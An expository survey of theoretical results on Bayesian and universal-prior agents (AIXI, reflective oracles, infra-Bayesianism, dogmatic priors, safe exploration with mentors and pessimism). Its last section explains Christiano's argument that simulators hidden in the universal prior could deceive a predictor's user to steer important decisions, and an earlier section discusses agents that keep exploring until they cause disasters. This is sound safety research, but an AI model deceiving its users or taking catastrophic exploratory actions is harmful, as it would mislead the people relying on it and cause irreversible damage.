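Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that Bayesian agents are too sure of themselves even when their priors rule out no finite sequence of data. In one example, an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to judge whether it eventually repeats. The agent can be open-minded, meaning that whatever it has seen, some continuation would make it at least 50% confident that the sequence repeats, and another would bring its confidence below 50%. A trickster can then show it repeating digits until it leans towards repetition, irregular ones until it leans the other way, and so on forever. The agent never settles on an answer, although it was certain that it would.

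Belot proves that sequences like this are "typical" in a topological sense. This means that if two players take turns adding digits to the sequence, as many as they like each time, a player who wants the agent to fail can ensure that it does, whatever the other player does. But this sense of "typical" has little to do with probability. The same player could also keep the proportion of 1s from ever settling down, yet when the digits come from a fair coin, we should still be almost certain that it will settle at one half.

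Adam Elga answers Belot in *Bayesian Humility* by giving up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Without this axiom, a Bayesian may doubt that its beliefs will converge to the truth. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that the modest beliefs Elga recommends allow an agent to become certain of a false hypothesis. *Pride and Probability* keeps Belot's notion of typicality and shows that success is typical for several natural classes of question, though every sufficiently complex class includes some questions for which it is not. Belot's theorem therefore stands, but his charge of arrogance is more convincing against an agent that has left the truth out of its hypotheses.

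### Why a predictor cannot be one of its own hypotheses

An obvious remedy is to include every hypothesis that might be true. The universal prior includes all the computable ones, which according to Hutter covers all of today's valid theories of physics. It also works for some sources that are not computable. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can calculate, so no hypothesis in the class is exactly right. Pierre-Simon Laplace's simple rule, which predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, can learn any such number. Hutter shows that the universal mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable forecaster, including Laplace's rule, by at most about the length of the forecaster's program, so the mixture learns the coin's bias too.

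The philosopher Hilary Putnam identified a limit to this strategy in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the digit that the predictor considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. Against Laplace's rule, this produces 010101…, a simple pattern that the rule never learns. In general, the predictor gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per digit. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing its forecasts. If the predictor were a mixture that gave this sequence a positive weight, its total loss would be finite. A mixture that includes every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable.

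A predictor with more computing power would have the same problem. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) considers a predictor with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. This predictor could predict some sequences that defeat the universal predictor, but we could then construct new sequences that defeat the stronger predictor, and so on for still stronger ones.

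The limit matters most when an agent shares its world with others like itself, or has to predict its own actions. For example, Alice and Bob might play a game repeatedly, each assuming that the other chooses every move with the same fixed probabilities. Both assumptions are false, because each player adjusts to what they have learned about the other. Alice could consider a wider class of strategies, including ones that learn. But if Bob does the same, his best strategy may be more complicated than any in the class, and so missing from Alice's hypotheses.

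Economists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players whose beliefs cover that class. Over the next two decades, researchers proved several impossibility results and found only small classes that worked, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) recount in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

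### Learning part of a pattern

An agent that can't model its whole environment might still learn the parts that follow a rule. Consider a sequence in which every even-numbered digit copies the digit before it, and the odd-numbered digits can be anything, such as 00 11 11 00 11. If the odd digits come from a fair coin, the whole sequence has a computable source, and a predictor using the universal prior learns the rule. The problem is harder when no computable source generates the odd digits, perhaps because whoever chooses them is responding to the predictor. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, compare this with learning to label images of letters, where the relation between an image and its label may be simple even if nothing simple determines which images appear.

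Lattimore and colleagues proved that the universal prior in its usual form can fail to learn the copying rule. It can fail because some of its probability is missing, lost to programs that stop printing. In the proof, they pick a number n and build a string one digit at a time. Whenever the prior gives one continuation a probability above 2^−n, they add the other digit. Each such step discards at least 2^−n of probability, so the process must end, at a string for which neither continuation has a probability above 2^−n. The string itself is much more probable, because a program needs only the number n to print it. For n = 1,000, its probability is roughly 2^−20 or more, ignoring a constant factor, compared with at most 2^−999 for both continuations together. The predictor therefore assigns a probability close to 1 that no digit follows this string.

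Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings together and then write every digit twice. The resulting sequence always obeys the copying rule, but infinitely often the predictor gives a substantial probability to the sequence ending just before a digit in an even position. Its probability for the correct digit therefore does not converge to 1.

This fault is narrower than it sounds, because the predictor predicts that the sequence will end, not that the next digit will be wrong. If we rescale its probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they always add up to 1, as Solomonoff did, it learns the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues prove that it also learns any other computable rule that sometimes abstains but is always right when it makes a prediction. Predicting an ending could still matter for AIXI, whose standard formula treats an ending as zero reward from then on. Lattimore and colleagues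 left open whether the rescaled predictor learns rules that hold only with some probability, such as an even digit copying the one before it 90% of the time.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around arguments like Putnam's. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", and the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than p and always answers no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

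A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the only case in which the rules allow a random answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle can answer consistently in this way for all programs at once.

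The oracle also divides the probability that a program never answers between the outputs 0 and 1, so their probabilities always add up to 1. The hypotheses can then be all the sources that a program with oracle access can generate. This class includes a predictor that does at least as well as a weighted mixture of the entire class, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. A program can still be written to output whichever digit this predictor rates less likely. But the predictor gives that program some weight and learns to predict it, until the forecast is 1/2 and the program's output is random.

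Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they provide one. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the class. They prove that such players, in an infinitely repeated game whose rules they know, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. A similar result holds when players don't know the rules but use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acting for a time as if it were true.

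Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, nevertheless describe the grain of truth problem as open, because they want a class that is natural as well as general. The proof also relies on the strong assumption that all the players use the same oracle. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, they could consistently both expect everyone to keep left, or both expect everyone to keep right. A shared oracle settles this in advance, but real agents would have to coordinate some other way. Reflective oracles are also at best limit-computable, so a program can approximate one, but there is no way to compute when its answers have stopped changing.

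Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns partial patterns, including the copying rule. The proof relies on hypotheses that consult the predictor itself. One of these follows the copying rule for even digits and repeats the predictor's forecasts for odd ones, so it has the same loss as the predictor on the odd digits, whatever they are. Because this hypothesis is in the class and has a positive weight, the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's total loss by only a fixed amount. All of that excess must come from the even digits, so the predictor's forecasts for them converge to the right answer. Neither the predictor nor the hypothesis needs a correct model of the odd digits. This argument doesn't apply to the ordinary universal prior, because its class doesn't include hypotheses that consult the predictor.

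Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give only a range, for example that the probability of rain on the day after a storm is between 60% and 80%. If describing the rule takes 20 bits, including a fixed overhead, the predictor's forecasts will be more than 10 percentage points outside the range at most 693 times on average. A rule that gives an exact probability is a special case, so for this predictor Kusum answers the question that Lattimore and colleagues left open, though it remains open for the ordinary predictor.

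Kusum's reflective predictor also avoids the coin agent's most obvious failure. Whenever the coin agent gives heads a probability of about 75%, heads comes up only half the time. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, which means roughly that if it keeps making forecasts between 70% and 80%, the proportion of those that come true ends up between 70% and 80%.

### Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

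Reflective oracles help an agent reason about others of similar power, but the agent may also face something more powerful than itself. Kosoy and Pathak note that realizability fails in this case too. A common alternative, agnostic learning, makes no assumptions about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy in a given class. But in reinforcement learning, agnostic learning usually takes an impractical amount of data.

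Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution. A hypothesis is true if its set contains the actual distribution, so it can describe one part of the world correctly and leave the rest open. Under a given hypothesis, the agent judges each action by the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives the action, and chooses the action for which this value is highest.

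For the coin, one such hypothesis is that the probability of heads on each flip is somewhere between 25% and 75%, and may change from flip to flip. This is true of a fair coin. An agent with this hypothesis will pay at most 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, so it doesn't overpay as the Bayesian agent did. But it will turn down the ticket at 40 cents, although the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, and it will turn down a ticket on tails at the same price. It will buy both tickets together for 80 cents, because one of them is sure to pay $1. These preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, so the agent is not an expected-utility maximizer.

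This caution can leave the agent with no basis for choosing between actions. If a hypothesis allows the worst possible outcome whatever the agent does, all actions are equally bad in the worst case. The agent therefore has to learn hypotheses precise enough to tell its options apart.

Kosoy and Pathak study this kind of learning in a simple setting called robust bandits. The learner doesn't know at the start which hypothesis is true. In each round, it picks an option, or arm. An adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward. The learner's regret is the total reward it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, minus the total reward it received.

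This standard is less demanding than the usual one. Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.5, and the true hypothesis specifies only that a second arm's reward is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. The first arm has the better worst case. If the second arm in fact gives 0.9 every time, a learner that never tries it misses out on 0.4 per round and still has no regret by this standard. But if the learner's class also includes the hypothesis that the second arm gives 0.9, that hypothesis is true as well. A guarantee of low regret applies to every true hypothesis, so the learner now has to discover the better arm.

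Kosoy and Pathak prove that an efficient learner exists for one family of these problems. The arms and the outcomes are points in balls, possibly with many dimensions, the rewards are linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps an estimate of the average outcomes that are possible for each arm, and plays the arm that looks best in the worst case. It continues with that arm until the average outcome is too far from what the estimate allows, then widens the estimate and chooses again. Over T rounds, its regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the regret per round falls towards zero. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. (Kosoy and Pathak had a learner whose regret grew as T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement.)

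The problem becomes NP-hard after small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all ways to divide probability among a list of possibilities) or replacing the ball of arms with a cube. An efficient learner for either of these versions would also give efficient algorithms for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

In both cases, Kosoy and Pathak encode the well-known hard problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The value of the best arm gives the number of links in the best split, so finding that arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. The agent has to work out the worst case for a vast number of possible actions. They also give an example in which an agent that knew the true hypothesis could easily find the best arm, but learning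 to choose well is still hard. The difficulty largely disappears when there are only a few arms, since a standard algorithm then learns efficiently, but an agent that plans long sequences of actions rarely has so few.

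## How a prior can lock in bad behaviour, and why exploring is no safe cure

An agent that includes the truth among its hypotheses will predict well in the long run, but it may still act badly. It learns only about the actions it takes, so a bad enough prior can keep it from ever trying the actions that would correct its beliefs. This can happen even with a universal prior, which gives every computable environment a positive weight.

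### Why the universal machine hardly matters for prediction

The rule that complexities on two universal machines differ by at most a constant is called the invariance theorem. If K(x) and K′(x) are the complexities of an object x on the two machines, and c is the length of an interpreter that runs the first machine's programs on the second, then for every x

K′(x) ≤ K(x) + c.

The theorem limits how much a change of machine can hurt a predictor. The change lowers the weight of any hypothesis by a factor of at most 2^c, so it adds at most c bits to the total prediction loss, however long the data run. As few as 100 digits of data can undo the bias from a 100-bit interpreter.

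A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but an agent that turns left doesn't find out what was on the right. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this is why AIXI can't have an invariance theorem. AIXI learns how much reward its own policy brings, but its beliefs about policies it doesn't follow may stay wrong forever.

### The dogmatic prior

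To prove this, Leike and Hutter begin with any computable policy, for example one that always does nothing, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They then define one extra environment, ν (the Greek letter nu). As long as the agent does nothing, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. If the agent ever does anything else, ν pays zero reward from then on. The new prior is

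ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + ε/2 · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight, so ξ′ is still universal. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows.)

Let ε be 0.01. The environment ν then has 0.5/0.505 of the total weight, or about 99%, and ξ has the remaining 1%. Suppose the agent does nothing for a million steps. Both ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, and ν still has 99%.

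Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are scaled as before, so no policy has a value above 1. If the agent departs from the policy, its expected value is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most 0.0099. If it continues to do nothing, ν and ξ predict the same rewards. Suppose these have an expected value of 0.02. The agent will then continue to do nothing, even if any other action would give a reward of 1 at every step. Because it never departs, it never sees the evidence that would refute ν. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. The agent will depart from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it.

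Requiring a machine with short interpreters does not exclude such priors. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a tidier construction in which the ordinary mixture has a weight of exactly ε. With ε at 0.01, the interpreter that runs ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine needs only seven bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy like "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. A predictor would lose at most seven bits in total from this change of machine, while an agent may lose nearly all the reward it could have had.

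A dogmatic prior can also lock in policies less extreme than doing nothing. If AIXI earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, such a prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI is choosing between slot machines, the prior can keep it playing any one of them, as long as that machine pays something. Other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if their hypotheses include environments in which a mistake can be permanent. One exception is an agent that looks further ahead as it gets older and considers only environments with a limited number of states, where it can get from any state to any other.

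### What remains of AIXI's optimality

A second construction makes AIXI indifferent to what it does. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and counts only the rewards from its first m steps. Leike and Hutter define a universal machine on which every program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the earlier bits, so the environment is equally likely to receive either action, whichever one the agent chooses. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This indifference prior is less troubling than the dogmatic one, because it works only for a fixed lifetime and its machine has no program shorter than m bits.

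Leike's thesis adds a prior that disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl runs a program only if it can prove, in a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic, that the program will perform at least as well as its own estimate. Leike constructs a universal machine on which any such proof would also prove that the formal system is consistent. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never finds a program it can run.

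These results weaken the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. AIXI has the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence only if the measure and the agent use the same prior. For any deterministic version of AIXI, we can choose a universal prior under which it scores almost 0 and the best agent scores almost 1. Most of this prior's weight goes to an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. Under another universal prior, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

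Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Any rival that might beat a given policy must at some point choose a different action after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it takes the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in all of them.

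Hutter wrote in 2005 that AIXI was expected to be universally optimal. Leike concludes that it is only a "relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of prior. This seems right, although the theorems prove only that bad universal priors exist, and a sensible designer would not choose a dogmatic one on purpose. But it is hard to say what makes a universal machine natural. Markus Müller tried to answer this using how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the equations had no solution. Some researchers also argue that even an ordinary universal prior gives a lot of weight to malign hypotheses, which could make threats of the same kind.

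### Two defences that undercut each other

The choice of machine also matters more for prediction than the invariance theorem suggests, because computable approximations of the universal prior may not converge. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary machine, and defenders answer that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that no program can compute the prior, and defenders answer that programs can approximate it, but their first answer may not hold for these approximations.

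By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different predictors may do this to different sequences. Laplace's rule, for example, gives probability zero to the infinite sequence 010101…, and its predictions stay near 1/2 however long the sequence runs, while a predictor that gives some weight to alternating digits soon becomes, and remains, almost certain of each next digit.

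Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence. Two approximations of the universal prior can differ in this way because they use different machines or approximate the same machine by different methods.

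A designer could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. The approximations would then converge, but only because the designer had assumed in advance that certain computable worlds are impossible. The universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender could instead treat the approximations only as tools for estimating a real, uncomputable prior. But a physical system probably can't have such a prior, since it can presumably act only on what it can compute. The dilemma isn't a problem for Bayesians who already think a prior expresses substantive personal assumptions, but it undermines the idea of an objective starting point for AI.

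### Exploring more

More exploration is the obvious cure for an agent that never tests its beliefs. Laurent Orseau proved that in some environments AIXI stops exploring too soon, because it decides that its current strategy is good enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will always give 0 and a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the start.

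With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the beginning is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, it is then about 99% sure that the action will never give one, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent will therefore never try again, even if the action starts giving rewards at step 200.

Theorists have therefore looked for asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the most it could still achieve from its current position. The definition doesn't involve a prior, so nobody can rig it by choosing one, as they can with Legg and Hutter's measure. The strong form requires this convergence with probability 1. The weak form, which Thompson sampling satisfies, requires only that the agent's average shortfall over time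 goes to zero.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, the first agent that satisfies the strong form. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, which are plans to learn as much as possible in a given number of steps. The more information it expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next action. The prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring falls to zero. Inq can still explore infinitely often, just as an event with probability 1/t at each step t will keep happening if the steps are independent. Inq relies on randomness for this, and Lattimore and Hutter had proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent can satisfy the strong form.

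Asymptotic optimality does not require an agent to avoid traps. If every action in a trap yields zero reward, zero is the most the agent can still achieve, so whatever it does there is optimal.

### Why trying everything is dangerous

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which the agent could pull out its own power cable, and the agent does so only three times. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth attempt, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experiences in both environments, so it would never make the fourth attempt in the second one either. It would keep missing the maximum reward there, and so would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to any finite number of attempts,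 so the agent must make infinitely many.

If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving an endless series of them is zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops having opportunities to make such attempts. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without these opportunities incapacitated. They reason that a person or an autopilot in the real world must have lost much of its ability to act if nothing it did could destroy it. The term fits less well for a chess program, which never had this ability.

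The theorem assumes that the true environment never lets an agent earn close to the maximum reward indefinitely. An agent already earning that much would lose almost nothing by ignoring the fourth attempt. The theorem also requires the agent to be optimal in all computable environments, including the absurd one that rewards it for pulling out the cable. For agents that satisfy only the weak form, Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result about opportunities that arise regularly.

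The theorem applies to any event the agent could cause, including its own destruction or a disaster for everyone else. But it describes only what happens eventually, and an agent that explored less and less might run for centuries before doing anything terrible. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal than against exploration in general. Cohen and colleagues themselves consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, just as it was reasonable for one of them, as a child, not to test whether jumping from high enough would let him fly.

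Like that child, the dogmatic agent avoids an untested action because it might do permanent harm, and neither can find out whether it would without taking the risk. The agent's fear is unfounded, unlike the child's, but the agent has no safe way to learn this from its own experience.

### Lower standards and mentors

One response is to expect less of the agent, because no policy does well in every environment. If one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent has no idea which is which, any policy will do badly in at least one of the two possible worlds. Leike therefore considers only recoverable environments, in which an agent that has made mistakes can regain most of the lost value by switching to the best policy. There, if the discounting also meets certain conditions, an asymptotically optimal agent's average loss per step goes to zero. This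 result is useful where there is no serious danger, but it does not cover the permanent mistakes that make exploration unsafe.

Another response is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. They tested it in a grid world with inescapable traps and a mentor who knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, because all three explored until they fell into traps.

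The mentor only has to avoid danger, not recognize it. This matters because a person might never carry out some long and disastrous series of actions, yet fail to see the danger if an agent proposed it. However, Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts on its own, it may generalize badly from what it has seen and enter a trap that the mentor never went near.

### Pessimism about the unprecedented

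Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious when it acts on its own too. At each step, the agent collects its models of the world, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst of these models. To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, it picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It hands over control if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

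Cohen and Hutter prove that, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. The proof uses much the same device as the dogmatic prior. For any event that the agent's models are powerful enough to recognize, there is a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no evidence can favour the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always considers this model, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The designers don't need to list the disasters they fear, or even be able to describe them.

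The required level of pessimism, β, can be extreme. The chance of failure is at most 1 − β divided by the prior weight of the model that predicts disaster. If this weight is one in 10,000, guaranteeing a chance of failure of at most 1% requires a β of at least 99.9999%. For a realistic model of the world, the weight would be far smaller. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model has gained weight by the time the agent takes over.

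Unlike the dogmatic agent, the pessimistic one can overcome a groundless fear. If the mentor causes the feared event and rewards continue, those rewards refute the model that predicted disaster. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become rare. They assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that rewards in the true world stay above some positive minimum.

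The agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so its pessimism discourages new discoveries as well as preventing new disasters. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, but they hope approximations will keep some of its safety. Others apply pessimism directly to imitating a trusted person.

Even a very pessimistic agent does not always copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails only 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who saw only the choices would eventually become 99% sure that the coin was biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. Reaching that level of confidence is itself an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent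 will probably not make the choice that causes it. The mentor must then make that choice, although the agent's earlier choices supplied most of the evidence of bias.

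## The argument that the universal prior contains manipulative hypotheses

The dogmatic prior misleads an agent because someone has built an unusual universal machine for that purpose. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that even an ordinary universal prior contains hypotheses that could mislead its user just as badly. Some short programs compute entire universes, and the inhabitants of those universes may have reasons to manipulate anyone who makes decisions with the prior. The argument has not been proved, and it depends on guesses about the lengths of programs nobody has written and about what the inhabitants of imaginary universes would want.

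### How simulated people could control a prediction

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, fleshes out Christiano's argument, which has six steps:

1. The universal prior weights programs by their length and ignores how long they take to run. Some short programs therefore compute whole universes with simple laws.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and gradually gains control of its surroundings.
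3. Some of the inhabitants work out that a short program computes their universe. They realize that their actions can change what such a program outputs, and so change the predictions of anyone who uses the prior.
4. They look for situations in other universes where someone will use the prior to make an important decision, and work out what data that person will have.
5. They write those data in a part of their own universe that a short program could read off as its output. The program then matches everything the user has seen, so it keeps its weight while Bayes' rule eliminates its rivals.
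6. When the decision comes, they write whatever continuation will lead the user to do what they want.

Suppose we use the prior to predict what someone will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. The program that simulates the universe may be the shortest, because the universe probably started in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. But it must also pick out one person's typing from everything else, which takes many bits. Another program might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and display the typing somewhere easy to find. If that program is shorter, those inhabitants control much of the prediction.

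Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to write "exec" with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the new language had security features that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

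### Counting the bits

Malign hypotheses matter only if they are short enough to compete with the honest hypothesis, the program that computes the user's own universe and reads off what the user's camera records. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a method of comparing them from Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Each program has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to the place where it should read the data. For simplicity, Wei Dai assumes that both universes have the same laws. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

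| Part of the program | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Pointer | 200 bits (to the user's camera) | 190 bits (to the simulators' output) |
| Total | 600 bits | 590 bits |

The malign program needs no extra bits for the simulators' computers or plans, because these develop from the starting conditions as the program runs. Its advantage of 10 bits gives it 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the honest program. Both programs match all the data so far, and further data that both predict correctly will not change this ratio. If we ignore all other programs, the predictor assigns 99.9% probability to whatever the simulators write next. But if the simulators' pointer took 210 bits instead of 190, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the honest program. The conclusion depends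 on small differences between large bit counts, and nobody knows how to estimate those counts to within 10 bits.

The argument therefore needs a reason to expect the simulators' pointer to be shorter. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy bases one on "bridge rules", which translate between the laws of physics and the predictor's data. The laws describe things like quantum fields, whereas the data are the pixels of a camera. The honest hypothesis therefore needs a long and messy bridge rule, and it must also pick out this particular camera instead of, say, a clump of dust in outer space. Simulators can write their output in the simplest physical quantities they can control, such as the spins of certain electrons. If this saves 100 bits, the odds in favour of the simulation are 2^100 to 1.

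Wyeth was sceptical at first, partly because the simulators also have to pick out the right planet in the universe they are imitating. But they already have much of this information because they imitate only decision-makers. Wyeth also used to think that if an ideal reasoner took the possibility of being in a simulation seriously, we should too, in which case there was no attack.

Wyeth now thinks there is something like a mistake in the universal prior, because it gives no extra weight to worlds in which something is computing its predictions. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so we aren't surprised that its data come from a camera on a robot rather than from the inside of a star. Under the universal prior, this is a coincidence that takes bits to specify, and the existence of simulators would explain it. Wyeth compares this reasoning to arguing that, because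 you could so easily have been a rock, a thinking being must have created the universe with you in mind.

Kosoy illustrates the same flaw with an example in which someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes. No physicist would take this seriously, because nothing in physics makes that camera special. But "every pixel is black" is very simple to state in terms of the AI's own data, so the hypothesis takes only a few more bits to specify than ordinary physics.

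Xu estimates how short a malign hypothesis might be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented it in as little as 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu's final range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. These figures are very rough. The 6-byte program is that short only in a programming language that happens to suit it, and nobody has shown that any starting pattern of this size would lead to intelligent life. The estimate also omits the bytes needed to pick out one user's data from everything else the simulators might want to imitate.

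Xu argues that the simulators can reduce that penalty by being selective. They need to predict well only for users whose universal machine gives the simulators' own universe a short program, and Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion users qualify. They can also ignore all but the most important decisions, perhaps one in 1,000. Together these restrictions reduce the penalty by 30 to 40 bits. A program without simulators could in principle make the same selection by searching for people who use the prior and copying their data unaltered. One of the main unresolved disagreements is whether such a program would take more bits than a universe in which life evolves by itself.

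### Whether the simulators could succeed

One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and later starts to deceive must be longer than one which only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the malign program contains only the rules of a universe, with no instruction to deceive, and that the universe's inhabitants decide to do so themselves. This answers the objection as stated, but the program must still specify a civilization that would make that decision. If only one in 1,000 such civilizations would attempt the deception, specifying one that does takes about 10 bits.

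The simulators also need a suitable place to write. The simplest rule for reading data from the Game of Life might start at the first step, long before anyone is alive to influence it. Christiano points out that the honest hypothesis has the same problem, because it can't start reading before the user's camera exists. A late starting time need not take many bits, since short programs can specify enormous numbers. Another simple rule might read a cell at every time step, faster than the simulators could compute the next prediction. Xu suggests that they could calculate the whole message before broadcasting it, but concedes that physics might prevent them from controlling some channels.

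A more serious difficulty is that the simulators can't see which part of their universe a program is reading, because the output doesn't affect anything inside the universe. They have to guess which reading rules are short and write their message in many places. Most of their guesses will fail, but most rules for reading a universe will also fail to pick out a particular camera. The simulators therefore only need to succeed more often than an ordinary camera does by luck. This seems plausible for a civilization that completely understands its own physics, but it is still a guess.

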